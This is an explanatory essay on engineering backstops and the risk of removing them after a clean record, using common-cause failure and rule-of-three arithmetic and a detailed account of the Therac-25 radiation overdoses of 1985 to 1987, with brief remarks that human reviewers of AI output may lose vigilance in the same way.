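# Engineering cases where backstops were removed after primary systems seemed reliable

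## What a backstop does, and why a clean record can mislead

A backstop is a separate protection, mechanical or human, meant to prevent harm when the primary system, the part expected to do the job safely, fails. Examples are the relief valve on a boiler and the second pilot in an airliner. A good primary system rarely fails, so its backstop is idle most of the time but still adds weight, wages or other expense. Several times since the 1970s, designers and operators have removed a backstop, or let it decay, because the primary system seemed dependable. Well-documented cases involve the Therac-25 radiation machine, airline pilots' flying skill, the Boeing 737 MAX and the drivers of partly automated cars. In other cases, engineers first measured what they would lose by removing a backstop, and their decisions to remove it have proved sound. People now face the same decision about human checks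 on AI systems that are usually right.

A microwave oven has both a primary system and a backstop. The primary system is the controls and the magnetron, the tube that produces the microwaves. They heat the food and should do so only when the door is closed. The backstop is an interlock, a device that physically prevents a machine from running in a dangerous state. In the oven, a switch at the door cuts off the microwaves when the door opens. If a fault in the controls signals the magnetron to start while somebody is wiping out the inside, that is a demand, an occasion when the primary system fails and the backstop has to act.

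The US federal standard, eCFR's *Microwave ovens*, requires at least two working interlocks and forbids any design in which the failure of a single component disables them all. If a required interlock stops working, a monitor must shut the oven down until someone repairs it. Without the monitor, a cook could not discover the failure until the interlock was needed, because the oven would still heat food normally. FDA's *Microwave Ovens*, the regulator's guide for consumers, describes the two interlocks as independent, and any estimate of the chance that both will fail depends heavily on whether that is true.

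### Multiplying two small chances

Let p be the chance that the primary system fails on a given use, and q the chance that the backstop then fails too. If p is 3 in 1,000 and q is 1 in 100, the chance of harm on each use is p × q, or 3 in 100,000. A fairly ordinary backstop has made harm a hundred times less likely, which is why engineers like to layer protections.

The multiplication is valid only if the failures are independent, meaning that one protection failing does not make the other more likely to fail. Sakharov (2026), in *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics*, a study of protection at the Large Hadron Collider, calls this a strong assumption. Two protections may share a sensor, a power supply, a piece of software or a maintenance procedure. If they do, q must be the chance of a miss *given that the primary system has just failed*, which can be far higher than the miss rate in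 routine tests. A mains-powered smoke alarm might pass 99 of 100 monthly tests, but q is close to 1 for a fire started by a wiring fault that also cuts the alarm's power.

Engineers call this a common-cause failure: one fault, assumption or event that defeats both protections at once. Sakharov gives a simple formula for two protections. If c is the chance that a shared cause defeats both, then

chance that both fail = c + (1 − c) × p × q

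where p and q now cover only the failures that the shared cause does not produce. Keep p at 3 in 1,000 and q at 1 in 100, and let c be 1 in 10,000. The total comes to about 13 in 100,000, more than four times the earlier figure. The shared cause accounts for only about one in thirty of the primary system's failures, yet it produces three-quarters of the harm. Buying a backstop ten times better would barely help, since the total would fall only to about 10 in 100,000.

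Nuclear engineers have long put numbers on this overlap. The simplest model in NRC's *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2025), a handbook for analysts at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, uses a figure called beta, the share of a component's failures in which all similar components in its group fail too. *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures in High Safety-significant Safety-related Digital Instrumentation* (2022) uses betas of 0.045 for hardware and 0.429 for software in a case study of a digital system that shuts down a reactor. If two identical units each fail once in 100 demands and their failures are independent, both will fail once in 10,000 demands. With the hardware beta, both will fail about 5 times in 10,000 demands, and with the software beta, about 43 times. A second copy of the software therefore cuts the failure rate by only a little more than half.

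A second copy of a program is a poor backstop because it contains the same mistakes as the first. The Ariane 5 rocket that broke up on its first flight in 1996 had two computers tracking its position and movement, running in parallel so that one could cover for the other. According to *Application-layer Fault-Tolerance Protocols* (2016), their hardware and software were identical, and the programmers had left some number conversions without error handling because they judged them safe enough. One of those conversions failed, and the second computer offered no protection.

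Having separate teams write the two programs helps, but less than it would if the programs failed independently. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) reviews experiments, sponsored by NASA, the nuclear industry and others, in which pairing different programs cut the chance of failure on demand by a factor of ten to a hundred on average. If two programs each failed once in 10,000 demands and their failures were independent, they would fail together once in 100 million, an improvement by a factor of 10,000. The experiments repeatedly showed that the failures were linked.

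Physical differences between redundant components don't guarantee that they will fail independently either. The NRC handbook describes a 1998 event at the Sequoyah nuclear plant in which a motor-driven feedwater pump and a turbine-driven one both failed because of the packing that seals the pump. When one of two redundant components fails and the other then passes its test, the handbook requires analysts to assume the second could have failed too, because shared causes are rare enough that a passed test is the normal result even where one exists. Human backstops can also share causes of failure with the systems they check. Even a careful operator who checks a machine by reading its display depends on the same sensors as the machine.

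### What a record without harm can establish

Someone deciding whether a backstop is still worth keeping usually doesn't know p and q, which we have so far taken as given. Instead, they have a long run of uses in which nobody was hurt. There is a standard way to calculate how much they can infer from such a run.

If a system is used n times with no harm, we can be 95% confident that the chance of harm on each use is below about 3/n. This is called the rule of three. To derive it, let r be the chance of harm on each use. The chance of n uses with no harm is then (1 − r)ⁿ, which equals 0.05 when r is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. If r were any higher, n uses would produce at least one harm more than 95% of the time. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons, some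 of whom were then reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths. A surgeon with 100 such operations and no deaths can rule out a death rate much above 3%, but the true rate could still be well above zero.

The rule requires the trials to be independent of each other and the chance of harm to stay constant, as O'Reilly's *Statistics for Business* sets out. Using the result as a forecast also requires future use to resemble the trials. Removing the backstop breaks that condition. The harm-free run is a record of the primary system and the backstop working together, so it cannot be read as the record of either one alone.

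The error can be larger than it seems. Suppose a machine with a primary system and a backstop has run 100,000 times without harming anyone. By the rule of three, the chance of harm with both in place is at most about 3 in 100,000 per use. If the backstop catches 99 in 100 primary failures, independently of how the primary system fails, then the primary system fails 100 times as often as the two together, which could be as often as 3 times in 1,000 uses. Without the backstop, the next 100,000 uses could cause as many as 300 harms.

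Three hundred is the upper limit, and a machine that bad would have needed luck to keep a clean record. A better machine would need much less luck and could still produce alarming results. The table compares four primary systems of different quality over 100,000 runs each, all with the same 99-in-100 backstop.

| Failures of the primary system | Catches by the backstop | Chance that nobody is harmed | Harms in the next 100,000 uses without the backstop |
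|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 97% | 3 |
| 50 | about 50 | 61% | 50 |
| 100 | 99 | 37% | 100 |
| 300 | 297 | 5% | 300 |

A system that fails 50 times in 100,000 will more often than not have no accidents on record. From accidents alone, it would be hard to tell apart from the system in the top row, which fails less than a sixteenth as often. A better backstop makes the problem worse. If it caught 999 failures in 1,000, the same clean record would be compatible with a primary system that failed 3 times in 100 uses.

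The difference is in the second column. A log of every time the backstop stepped in would have held 3 entries for the best machine and nearly 300 for the worst, with no one hurt in either case. Such a log counts demands directly, so it measures the primary system, which the accident record cannot do while the backstop is working. Backstops also trip when nothing is wrong, and Sakharov separates these needless trips from failures to act, so an engineer has to decide which entries would have ended in harm. Even a rough count of near misses gives far more information about p than an exact accident count of zero.

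Some industries routinely track near misses. The NRC handbook draws on analyses of over 900 accident precursors at nuclear plants since 1969, and CCPS's *Process Safety Metrics*, a guide for the chemical industry, gives near misses their own tier of indicators. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) argues for hazard logs and audit trails in every company that builds dangerous equipment. It also contains perhaps the plainest example of a misleading combined record for a primary system and its backstop. The older Therac-20 had a software error that later killed patients on the Therac-25, but the Therac-20's hardware interlocks had limited the consequences.

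### Three ways to lose a backstop

When a designer leaves out a backstop, q becomes 1 and every failure of the primary system reaches the person it was going to hurt. The Therac-25 is the standard case. Thirty years after the accidents, Leveson's review *The Therac-25* found that software still often replaced hardware backups and interlocks in medical devices, aircraft, nuclear plants and weapons. The Boeing 737 MAX is another case, since its new flight-control software acted on one sensor although the aircraft carried two. Some removals of this kind have held up, and leaving a protection out can be sound when somebody has first counted how often it would be needed.

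The backstop may instead be a person who is unprepared for the failure in question. The main example is again the 737 MAX, whose pilots were the last protection against a fault in software that Boeing had left out of their training. Such a person may handle every other emergency very well, so q averaged over all emergencies would be low, but q for the untaught failure may be close to 1.

A backstop can also weaken while it stays in place, as the people responsible for it lose attention and skill. This happens in different ways to airline pilots who seldom fly by hand, drivers who are supposed to watch the road while the car steers, and trained employees who monitor self-driving cars during tests. Human reviewers of AI output may be following the same pattern. People are poor at watching for something that almost never happens. This loss is the hardest to notice because the person is still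 there and the procedure still lists the check. Suppose the primary system fails once in 1,000 uses, and the backstop's chance of missing a failure rises from 1 in 100 to 1 in 5. Expected harms rise from 1 to 20 in every 100,000 uses, even though the primary system performs as well as before.

An intervention log gives only partial warning of that drift, because fewer catches could mean either that the primary system has improved or that the person has stopped catching failures. To find out which, someone has to stage a failure and see whether the backstop acts. The test has to cover the whole response because, as Sakharov points out for the collider, showing that a sensor responds does not establish that the whole protection will work on demand. For a human backstop, that means testing whether the person notices the failure, understands it and acts in time, preferably when they are not expecting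 a test.

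## 1972 to 1985: How the Therac-25 came to rely on software for safety

The Therac-25 was a medical linear accelerator, a machine that speeds up electrons to make a beam for destroying tumours. Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a state-owned company that also designed nuclear reactors, made the machine. Eleven clinics installed one, five in the United States and six in Canada. For tumours near the surface, the machine sent electrons directly into the patient at energies from 5 to 25 million electron volts (MeV). For deeper tumours, it fired the electrons at a target, which gave off X-rays that reach further into the body.

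### The turntable and the two beams

Electron and X-ray treatments used the same accelerator, so a turntable with three positions changed the equipment between the beam and the patient. In the electron position, magnets swept the narrow beam across the treatment area to spread the dose. In the X-ray position, the beam hit the target, and the resulting X-rays passed through a cone-shaped flattener that evened them out. The third position held a mirror and a lamp that showed the operator where the beam would land. The accelerator was supposed to be off in the third position, so that position had no instrument for measuring dose.

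The flattener absorbs much of the radiation that enters it. Leveson and Turner explain that the accelerator therefore had to run at about 100 times the beam current used for electron treatment to deliver a useful dose. That current was safe only with the target and flattener in place. If the turntable was in either of its other positions, the electrons would reach the patient directly. A typical single treatment delivers about 200 rads (a unit of absorbed radiation), and a hundred times that is 20,000 rads. If the magnets were not sweeping the beam, most of that dose would fall on a small spot. For comparison, 500 rads over the whole body kills about half the people who receive it.

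The basic safety requirement of a two-beam machine is that the turntable must match the beam. Manufacturers had traditionally enforced this with electromechanical interlocks, which kept the beam off unless the right equipment was in place. On the Therac-25, the computer rotated the turntable, read its position from three small switches and checked that the position was correct. Because the same program set and checked the position, one programming error could both misplace the turntable and prevent the check from detecting it.

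### From the Therac-6 to the Therac-25

AECL's earlier accelerators relied on hardware for safety. In the early 1970s AECL went into partnership with a French company, CGR. Their first product, the Therac-6, produced only X-rays, at 6 MeV. The Therac-20 produced both X-rays and electrons, at up to 20 MeV. Each was a version of an older CGR machine that clinics had already used without a computer. The partners added a minicomputer, the PDP-11, to make the machines more convenient to operate, but the hardware could still run without it and kept the industry's standard interlocks. The Therac-20 had mechanical interlocks and independent circuits that monitored the sweeping of the electron beam. Because this hardware worked independently of the software, it could still protect patients if the program had an error.

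In the mid-1970s AECL developed a "double-pass" design that folded the long accelerating path back on itself. The design took up much less room, and it was cheaper to make because it could be powered by a magnetron, the kind of tube found in a microwave oven. AECL built a prototype with hardwired controls in 1976. The partnership with CGR lapsed in 1981, and the fully computer-controlled Therac-25 went on sale in late 1982.

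The Therac-25 was not adapted from a machine that could run without a computer, so it had no existing hardware interlocks to build on. AECL would have had to design them in again, and it decided not to duplicate all the protection in the earlier machines. It did keep an interlock system that could cut the power when hardware malfunctioned, but the computer monitored that system too, and it was meant to catch broken parts rather than mistaken instructions. AECL left out some of the earlier interlocks when it designed the new model rather than removing them from machines already in clinics, so a hospital buying a Therac-25 would have had little reason to notice the change.

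### Why AECL left the interlocks out

There is little documentation of why AECL left out the hardware interlocks. Leveson and Turner describe a general trend of companies deciding that interlocks were not worth the expense, or trusting software more than hardware, but they quote no AECL document that gives either reason. *The Atomic Energy Canada, Limited and Therac-25*, a history on the teaching site ComputingCases.org, mentions "some cost savings" from the omission but gives no figure. It also notes that computer control made setup faster, so a clinic could treat more patients in a day. Faster setup is a good reason to add a computer, but it doesn't explain leaving out a circuit that would have sat idle during normal treatment.

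The published accounts don't report who made the decision, how much it saved on each machine or whether anyone at AECL objected. Nor do they report whether anyone asked how often the Therac-20's interlocks had been needed, though the decision should have depended on that figure. Leveson and Turner could not obtain detailed information about AECL's management, software development or quality control, and inferred most of what they wrote on those subjects from letters and other sources. Leveson's *Medical Devices* (1995), an appendix to her textbook on system safety, attributes the gaps to the lack of any official investigation of the accidents.

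AECL's account is also missing. The company refused interview requests for *Fatal Dose* (Rose, 1994), a magazine account of the accidents. It sent a statement saying that Leveson and Turner's article was inaccurate in places, but a spokesman then declined to say where.

### One programmer and 2,700 hours of use

One person wrote the Therac-25's software over several years in assembly language, in which a programmer writes the processor's instructions almost one at a time. He based it on the Therac-6 software, begun in 1972, and AECL also reused routines from the Therac-20 to handle electron treatment. The programmer left the company in 1986, and none of the AECL employees who later testified in a lawsuit could describe his education or experience.

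The program ran several tasks in rapid alternation. One read the keyboard, one set up the treatment and another checked the state of the machine. They passed information through shared memory, and the program had no reliable way to make one task wait for another to finish. This allowed race conditions, where the result depends on which task acts first. A race condition can go unnoticed through months of normal use and then appear when an operator presses a key within a particular few seconds.

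AECL's testing was poorly suited to finding errors of that kind. The company's quality assurance manager testified that it had done a "small amount" of software testing on a simulator and most of the rest on the complete machine. In 1986 a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) complained that AECL seemed to lack documentation of what the software was supposed to do and how the company had tested it. AECL told the agency that it had no single test plan because it had tested the hardware and software, separately and together, over many years. At a meeting of the machine's users, the quality assurance manager said the software had been tested for 2,700 hours, but when the users pressed him, he explained that he meant "2,700 hours of use".

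If no dangerous failure happened in those 2,700 hours, the rule of three gives a rough upper limit on the rate of dangerous failures, at 95% confidence, of 3/2,700, or about one every 900 hours. A clinic that ran its machine for 40 hours a week would reach 900 hours in less than six months. Eleven such clinics could have had about two dozen dangerous failures a year between them without contradicting the test record.

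Even that modest result requires more than the rule's usual conditions of independent trials and a constant failure rate. It also assumes that somebody would have noticed a dangerous failure, that the program stayed the same throughout, and that clinic operators would later use the machine much as people had used it during those hours. There is evidence against the last two assumptions. Early operators complained that entering a treatment took too long, so before installing the first unit AECL changed the software to let them copy values by pressing the return key. Any hours logged before that change were on a different version of the program, used at a different pace. Operators also get faster with practice. Ed Miller, an FDA official who worked on the case, wrote in 1987 that testing was unlikely to find every error that depended on an operator acting at a precise moment. He pointed out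 that these machines had run for thousands of hours in the factory and in hospitals without an accident.

Clinical use soon provided a longer record. Rose reports that the Therac-25 at the Kennestone clinic in Marietta, Georgia, had given 20,000 irradiations before its first known overdose, in June 1985. The day before that overdose, the rule of three would have put the chance of an overdose below 1.5 in 10,000 per irradiation, a limit that still allows for three overdoses in the next 20,000.

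### The fault tree of March 1983

AECL's own estimates were far lower. In March 1983, with the machine already on sale, the company analysed its safety using a fault tree. An engineer drawing a fault tree starts from an accident, such as a patient receiving the wrong dose, and works backwards through the events that could cause it. Where several events must happen together, the engineer joins them at an AND gate and multiplies their probabilities, provided they are independent. Where any one event is enough, the engineer joins them at an OR gate and adds their probabilities, which is accurate enough when they are small.

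In its fault tree, AECL assigned a probability of 1 in 100 billion to "Computer selects wrong energy" and 4 in a billion to "Computer selects wrong mode". Leveson and Turner found no justification for either number in AECL's report.

The report listed its assumptions, which largely explain the numbers. The analysts assumed that testing on a simulator and in the field had reduced programming errors, and they left any remaining ones out of the analysis. They also assumed that software does not degrade through wear, fatigue or copying. The only causes of computer error they still considered were faulty components and random disturbances, such as electrical noise or a stray particle flipping a bit in memory.

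The figure of 10⁻¹¹ may have been a reasonable estimate of how often a stray particle would make the machine select the wrong energy. But the label on the box covers every way the computer could select the wrong energy, including a programming error. These causes meet at an OR gate, so their probabilities add, and leaving out programming errors had the same effect as setting their probability to zero. If that probability were only 1 in 100,000, the true figure for the box would be a million times the one AECL printed.

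The table shows how long a machine would have to run without a dangerous failure for the rule of three to support each figure. Leveson and Turner give the 1983 probabilities without a unit, so they are treated here as hourly rates.

| Failure rate per hour | Where the figure comes from | Failure-free hours needed |
|---|---|---|
| about 1 in 900 | the limit that 2,700 hours of use can establish | 2,700 |
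| 1 in 10,000 | AECL's later analysis, for any software failure | 30,000 |
| 4 in a billion | March 1983, "Computer selects wrong mode" | 750 million |
| 1 in 100 billion | March 1983, "Computer selects wrong energy" | 300 billion |

Three hundred billion hours is about 34 million years. The claim would still not be credible if the probabilities were read as chances per treatment. The figure of 1 in 10,000 comes from AECL's analysis after the accidents, and AECL justified it by the software's past performance. It was ten million times the earlier figure for selecting the wrong energy. Leveson and Turner still criticized it because AECL applied it to every kind of software failure, which they compared to giving every possible fault in a car the same failure rate.

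No regulator was independently checking these numbers when the machine reached the market. According to FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* record, the agency cleared the Therac-25 on 22 March 1983, the same month as the fault tree, as "substantially equivalent" to a device already on sale. Under this procedure, a manufacturer had to show that its product was as safe and effective as an existing one. That comparison is weak if the older device was safe because of hardware that the newer one lacks.

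### The fuses in Chicago

The best evidence of what the missing hardware had done came from a Therac-20, too late to affect the Therac-25's design. In April 1986, after two patients at a clinic in Tyler, Texas, had received overdoses within three weeks, the clinic's physicist traced the overdoses to a software error. If an operator entered a treatment, went back to change the type of beam and finished within about eight seconds, part of the program kept the old settings. Therac-20 users heard about the error informally from Therac-25 users, and some began to wonder about their own machines.

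Frank Borger, the physicist at the University of Chicago's Joint Center for Radiation Therapy, could not at first reproduce the error on his Therac-20. But the center used that machine to teach students, and he had noticed that whenever a new class began, fuses and breakers tripped and shut the machine down. This might happen three times a week while the beginners were practising, then not at all for months, and it had gone on ever since the center acquired the machine.

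Students make many more kinds of mistake than experienced operators, and they correct them in what Leveson and Turner call "creative methods of editing". Borger tried different sequences of edits and found that some coincided with blown fuses. After two months, he established that the fuses were blowing because of the same bug that had killed the patients in Tyler. He told the FDA, which notified other Therac-20 users late in 1986.

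On the Therac-20 the bug was a nuisance. When the software set the machine up wrongly, independent circuits monitoring the electron beam prevented the beam from turning on, and someone had to deal with a blown fuse. If the bug caused all the shutdowns in Chicago, which came three a week, that one center would have needed this backstop a dozen times during a four-week course, with no one hurt. An accident record for the machine would not have revealed the problem. The blown fuses were evidence that the backstop was intervening, but nobody had yet recognized them as such.

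The Therac-20's good record therefore depended on its software and hardware together. AECL reused some of the software in the Therac-25 but dropped much of the hardware, so the record did not apply to the new machine. Leveson notes more generally that software is neither safe nor unsafe by itself, because the same flaw can be harmless in one machine and deadly in another.

The Chicago shutdowns don't give a failure rate for ordinary clinics. Students trigger errors that trained staff avoid, so a count from one teaching machine could overstate the risk elsewhere. But experienced staff could trigger the bug too. The operator in Tyler did so because long practice had made her quick at the keyboard. Beginners and experts triggered it in different ways, and 2,700 hours of use might easily have included neither.

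### How far the record persuaded AECL

It is harder to show that AECL left the interlocks out *because* the older machines had done well. ComputingCases.org nearly claims this when it says, without citing a document, that the analysts in 1983 assumed the software had no design problems because the Therac-6 and Therac-20 programs had run for years without detectable errors. The fault tree's reliance on testing in the field gives this account some support, since it is an argument from past use. *Medical Devices* likewise concludes that AECL assumed its software was safe because it was reliable, and notes that the software worked tens of thousands of times before it overdosed anyone.

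The timing weakens the argument. AECL's analysts drew the fault tree after the company had designed the machine and put it on sale, so the analysis can show how the company thought but cannot have prompted the decision. The quality assurance manager also told a user that the Therac-20 and Therac-25 programs had been written independently from a common base. He was apparently unaware that the Therac-25 contained Therac-20 routines, so he, at least, could hardly have been relying on their record. The reuse was discovered only after the same bug turned up in both programs.

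Another source of confidence was the assumption that software does not wear out. This is literally true, since a program given the same inputs and timing will run the same way on its millionth use as on its first. Leveson explains that engineers of the period found this comforting because of their experience with electromechanical equipment, where nearly exhaustive testing could remove the design errors before anyone used the machine. The remaining failures came from parts wearing out, so an engineer could fairly treat a reliable machine as a safe one. Someone who applied the same reasoning to software would conclude that there was almost nothing left to fail. But a complicated program contains design errors from the first day, and they are far too numerous and well hidden for testing to remove them all.

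The Therac-25 only partly fits the pattern of a backstop removed because of a good safety record. A general belief about software and the wish to save money could have led AECL to the same design even if the Therac-20 had never existed, though the good record probably made the belief easier to hold. The record's influence is clearer outside the company. In 1987, a medical physicist quoted by Leveson and Turner wrote that his profession had perhaps been spoiled by the excellent safety record of accelerators, which came largely from machines with hardware interlocks.

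Even the history that AECL knew about offered the least evidence of safety where the new machine was most dangerous. The quality assurance manager knew that the Therac-25 program had started from the Therac-6 package, which had been used for years. But the Therac-6 produced only X-rays, so no operator had ever typed X-ray on it by mistake and then changed it to electron.

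## 1985 to 1988: The Therac-25 overdoses and the return of hardware protection

Between June 1985 and January 1987, the Therac-25 gave massive overdoses to six patients at four clinics. The machines stayed in use between accidents because AECL and often the clinics did not believe an overdose was possible. The table gives the dose estimates and outcomes that Leveson and Turner collected. A normal dose is about 200 rads.

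| Date | Clinic | Estimated dose (rads) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 June 1985 | Marietta, Georgia | 15,000–20,000, once or twice | Lost a breast and the use of one arm and shoulder |
| 26 July 1985 | Hamilton, Ontario | 13,000–17,000 | Severe hip damage; died of her cancer in November 1985 |
| December 1985 | Yakima, Washington | Unknown, but lower than in 1987 | Chronic skin ulcer, surgery, minor disability |
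| 21 March 1986 | Tyler, Texas | 16,500–25,000 | Paralysis; died of the overdose five months later |
| 11 April 1986 | Tyler, Texas | About 25,000 | Died of the overdose on 1 May 1986 |
| 17 January 1987 | Yakima, Washington | 8,000–10,000 | Died in April 1987 of complications related to the overdose |

These doses are rough estimates. When clinics later reproduced the malfunctions, they measured widely different doses because the software started the beam at different pulse rates on different machines.

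### The six accidents

The patient in Marietta was a 61-year-old woman having electron treatment near her collarbone after breast cancer surgery. When the beam came on, she felt intense heat and told the technician, "You burned me." The technician replied that this was not possible. The treatment-data printout was off that day, so there was no paper record. The clinic's physicist, Tim Still, later noticed a red mark on her back that matched the one on her front, as though a burn had gone through her body. He asked AECL whether the machine could fire electrons without the magnets sweeping the beam, and three days later its engineers told him it could not.

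In Hamilton seven weeks later, the machine stopped after five seconds and displayed an error message and "no dose". The operator pressed "P", for "proceed", four times, and each time the same thing happened. The machine then locked and required a full reset. A technician found nothing wrong, and the clinic treated six more patients that day. An autopsy found that the patient had died of cancer, but that she would have needed a hip replacement because of the radiation if she had lived.

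The first Yakima patient developed parallel red stripes on her hip. The staff suspected the slotted trays that sit in the beam, but someone had already thrown them away. They also X-rayed her heating pad, but its wires did not match the stripes. The hospital recorded the cause as unknown and recognized the injury as an overdose only after the second accident there, a year later.

In Tyler, a man came in for his ninth treatment after surgery to remove a tumour from his back. The operator typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electron, corrected it, and turned on the beam. The machine stopped with the message "Malfunction 54" and displayed a dose of 6 units out of the 202 she had requested, so she pressed "P" to proceed. The patient had felt the first burst as if someone had poured hot coffee on his back, and he was getting up to find help when the second hit his arm. The operator could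 not see or hear him, because the video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken. AECL's engineers ran tests for a day without reproducing the malfunction and suggested an electrical problem. An outside firm found none, and the clinic put the machine back into service on 7 April.

Four days later, the same operator made the same correction for a man with skin cancer on his face. The intercom was working this time, and she heard him moan. The clinic's physicist, Fritz Hager, shut the machine down and worked with her until they could produce Malfunction 54 at will. Hager needed practice before he could edit the treatment fast enough. An AECL engineer could not reproduce the malfunction until Hager explained that speed mattered.

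By January 1987, AECL had spent seven months negotiating corrections with the FDA and had not yet installed the Tyler corrections at Yakima. A patient there was due to receive a total of 86 rads. The operator had lined up the beam using the turntable's third position, which held the mirror and lamp. When he began the treatment, the machine ran for five or six seconds, then paused without displaying a dose. He pressed "P", and the patient then reported a burning sensation in his chest.

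### The edit that the program missed

Leveson and Turner reconstructed the Tyler fault from AECL's description of it to the FDA. It involved three of the program's tasks.

1. The operator types "x" and moves the cursor to the command line at the bottom of the screen. The keyboard task stores the type of treatment in a two-part variable and marks data entry as complete.
2. The set-up task reads one part of the variable, looks up the beam settings for X-rays and begins setting the magnets that bend the beam. This takes about 8 seconds, because there are several magnets and the program pauses for each.
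3. The operator notices the mistake, moves the cursor up, changes "x" to "e" and returns to the command line before the 8 seconds are over.
4. During the pauses, the set-up task is supposed to look for edits. But it looks only while a flag is on, and the routine that times the pauses turns that flag off at the end of the first one. It misses any edit made during the later pauses.
5. A third task reads the other part of the variable, which now specifies electrons, and rotates the turntable to the electron position.
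6. The set-up task finds data entry marked as complete and goes on to the next phase without looking up the beam settings again.

The screen now showed an electron treatment and the turntable was in the electron position, but the beam settings were still those for X-rays, which require about 100 times the current. The program does not seem to have checked the beam settings against the turntable position.

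AECL corrected the fault by leaving the flag on until all the magnets were set. It also had to correct an error in step 6, where the mark for completed data entry showed only that the cursor had reached the command line at some point. The operator might since have moved it away to make a change. AECL had already dealt with a "cursor up" problem in the technicians' service mode twice in 1985, and each time believed the problem was solved. Nobody has been able to establish whether it was related to the Tyler accidents.

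### The counter that returned to zero

At Yakima, the program had a check for a misplaced turntable, but an error elsewhere in the code could switch it off. During setup, a test routine ran several hundred times as it waited for other tasks to finish. On each pass, it added 1 to a shared variable called Class3. Another task checked the turntable only if Class3 was not zero, and blocked the beam if the position was wrong.

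Class3 was stored in a single byte, which can hold only 0 to 255. Adding 1 to 255 returned it to zero, so the program skipped the turntable check on every 256th pass. The operator at Yakima gave the "set" command just as Class3 returned to zero. The command should have moved the turntable into position for treatment, but the machine fired its full 25 MeV beam with the turntable still in the position meant for the lamp. No target was in the beam's path and no magnets were sweeping it, though the mirror scattered some of it.

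AECL corrected this by setting Class3 to a fixed nonzero value on every pass instead of incrementing it. Even if each "set" command had a 1 in 256 chance of coinciding with zero, a tester who tried it 50 times would have had about a four-in-five chance of seeing nothing wrong.

The errors at Tyler and Yakima were in different parts of the program and had different triggers, but both produced a powerful beam without the target and flattener in front of it. Nobody knows which errors caused the first three overdoses. Miller at the FDA thought the Hamilton accident probably had the same cause as the second Yakima accident.

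### Why the remaining checks failed

The Therac-25 still had several backstops after AECL left out the hardware interlocks. Operators could react to error messages, instruments measured the dose, and clinic physicists could investigate injuries. Confidence in the machine weakened all of these checks, and the dose instruments were also flawed.

Operators often saw error messages. A therapist at one clinic reported about 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days, all attributed to underdoses. Most messages did not involve patient safety, and the operator's manual did not explain the codes. After most of them, an operator could resume treatment by pressing "P", up to five times in a row. One operator involved in an overdose testified that her training had mentioned "so many safety mechanisms" that she thought overdosing a patient was virtually impossible. The Tyler clinic had treated more than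 500 patients over two years before its first accident, so pressing "P" had always seemed harmless there.

An AECL technician later testified that the error message "Malfunction 54" meant the dose had been either too high or too low. The operator had to rely on the dose display to know which, and the display was wrong. The machine measured radiation with ion chambers, and a concentrated beam at high current saturated them, or pushed them to the limit of what they could measure. The machine then displayed a low dose. This was a common-cause failure, because the beam that injured the patient also disabled the instrument meant to detect it. The low reading also made a second dose more likely, since an operator who saw 6 units delivered out of 202 had good reason to continue.

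After the Hamilton accident, AECL suspected that one of the three switches reporting the turntable's position had failed, so it added another human check, telling clinics to confirm the position by eye. Its letter to American users did not mention that a patient had been hurt. AECL then changed the switches so that the computer could still determine the position if any one of them failed, and added a software check that the turntable was moving properly. About three months after the accident, it told clinics to return to normal procedures. The first Yakima overdose happened in December, on a machine that already had the new switches.

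AECL wrote to hospitals that its analysis showed an improvement of "at least five orders of magnitude", or a factor of 100,000. But its engineers had never reproduced the switch failure, and AECL admitted in its report to the FDA that it could not be firm about the cause. Leveson and Turner guess that AECL multiplied the chance of a switch failing, typically about 1 in 100,000, by the chances of other protections failing.

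That calculation would apply only to accidents that began with the switch. If software errors accounted for just 1% of the risk of an overdose, a perfect repair of the switches would leave that 1% in place and so reduce the total risk by a factor of 100 at most. If software caused the Hamilton accident, as now seems likely, the repair may have done almost nothing to prevent another one.

The claim still influenced the staff at Yakima. Their physicist later wrote that with such an improvement in safety, they "did not believe that there could have been any accelerator malfunction". AECL supported that conclusion in February 1986 with two pages of technical reasons why the machine could not have caused the injury. It added that there had apparently been no similar injuries elsewhere, although it knew about Hamilton. The physicist might have caught the fault, but was relying on AECL's estimate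 of the machine's safety and its incomplete account of past accidents.

### The dispute over the turntable sensor

A consultant hired by the Hamilton clinic had already proposed a better protection in September 1985. He recommended verifying the turntable's position with a separate system that did not rely on the computer. He suggested a potentiometer, a device whose electrical resistance changes as it turns, to give a continuous reading of position.

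Gordon Symonds of Canada's Radiation Protection Bureau reviewed the Therac-25 and listed four changes it needed to meet the minimum requirements of Canadian law. On 8 November 1985 the bureau asked AECL to make changes based on his report and to install an independent interlock for the turntable. It also wanted any dose-rate malfunction to end the treatment, so that an operator could not resume it by pressing "P". In January 1986 a lawyer for the Hamilton clinic repeated the request for a potentiometer, citing four incidents with the turntable there.

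AECL did not install the interlock or remove the "P" key, but it cut the number of permitted retries from five to three. According to Symonds, AECL would have been compelled to meet the bureau's demands if the Tyler accidents had not changed everyone's priorities first.

An independent position sensor might well have prevented the second Yakima overdose, and perhaps the one at Hamilton. It probably would not have prevented the Tyler overdoses, because the turntable was correctly in the electron position and the error was in the beam settings. The bureau's other demand might have helped at Tyler, where the first patient received a second burst only because the operator could resume treatment with one key.

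Some clinics added safeguards without waiting for AECL. Vancouver installed an interlock that checked the current from the electron gun. AECL called the interlock redundant, but other users disagreed when they met in the summer of 1986. In a newsletter that autumn, Still asked whether the machine's safety relied "too much on the software interlock routines".

### Why the FDA required hardware

AECL first responded to the Tyler accidents by having clinics disable the key that moved the cursor up. In a letter on 15 April 1986, it told them to remove the key cap and fix the switch open with electrical tape, but did not explain why. The FDA objected that the letter described neither the defect nor the hazard. On 2 May it declared the machine defective and demanded a plan to correct it.

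A linear accelerator fires its beam in short pulses, and the Therac-25's existing software shut the beam off only after three high readings in a row. That took about 0.3 seconds, which was long enough to deliver a fatal dose at Tyler. AECL's first plan, in June, included a single-pulse shutdown, which would stop the beam after one high reading. Both the software and a separate circuit board would do this. The board would work without the software, by blocking the signal that triggers the next pulse. Only administrative staff would be able to reset it, so an operator could not override it by pressing "P".

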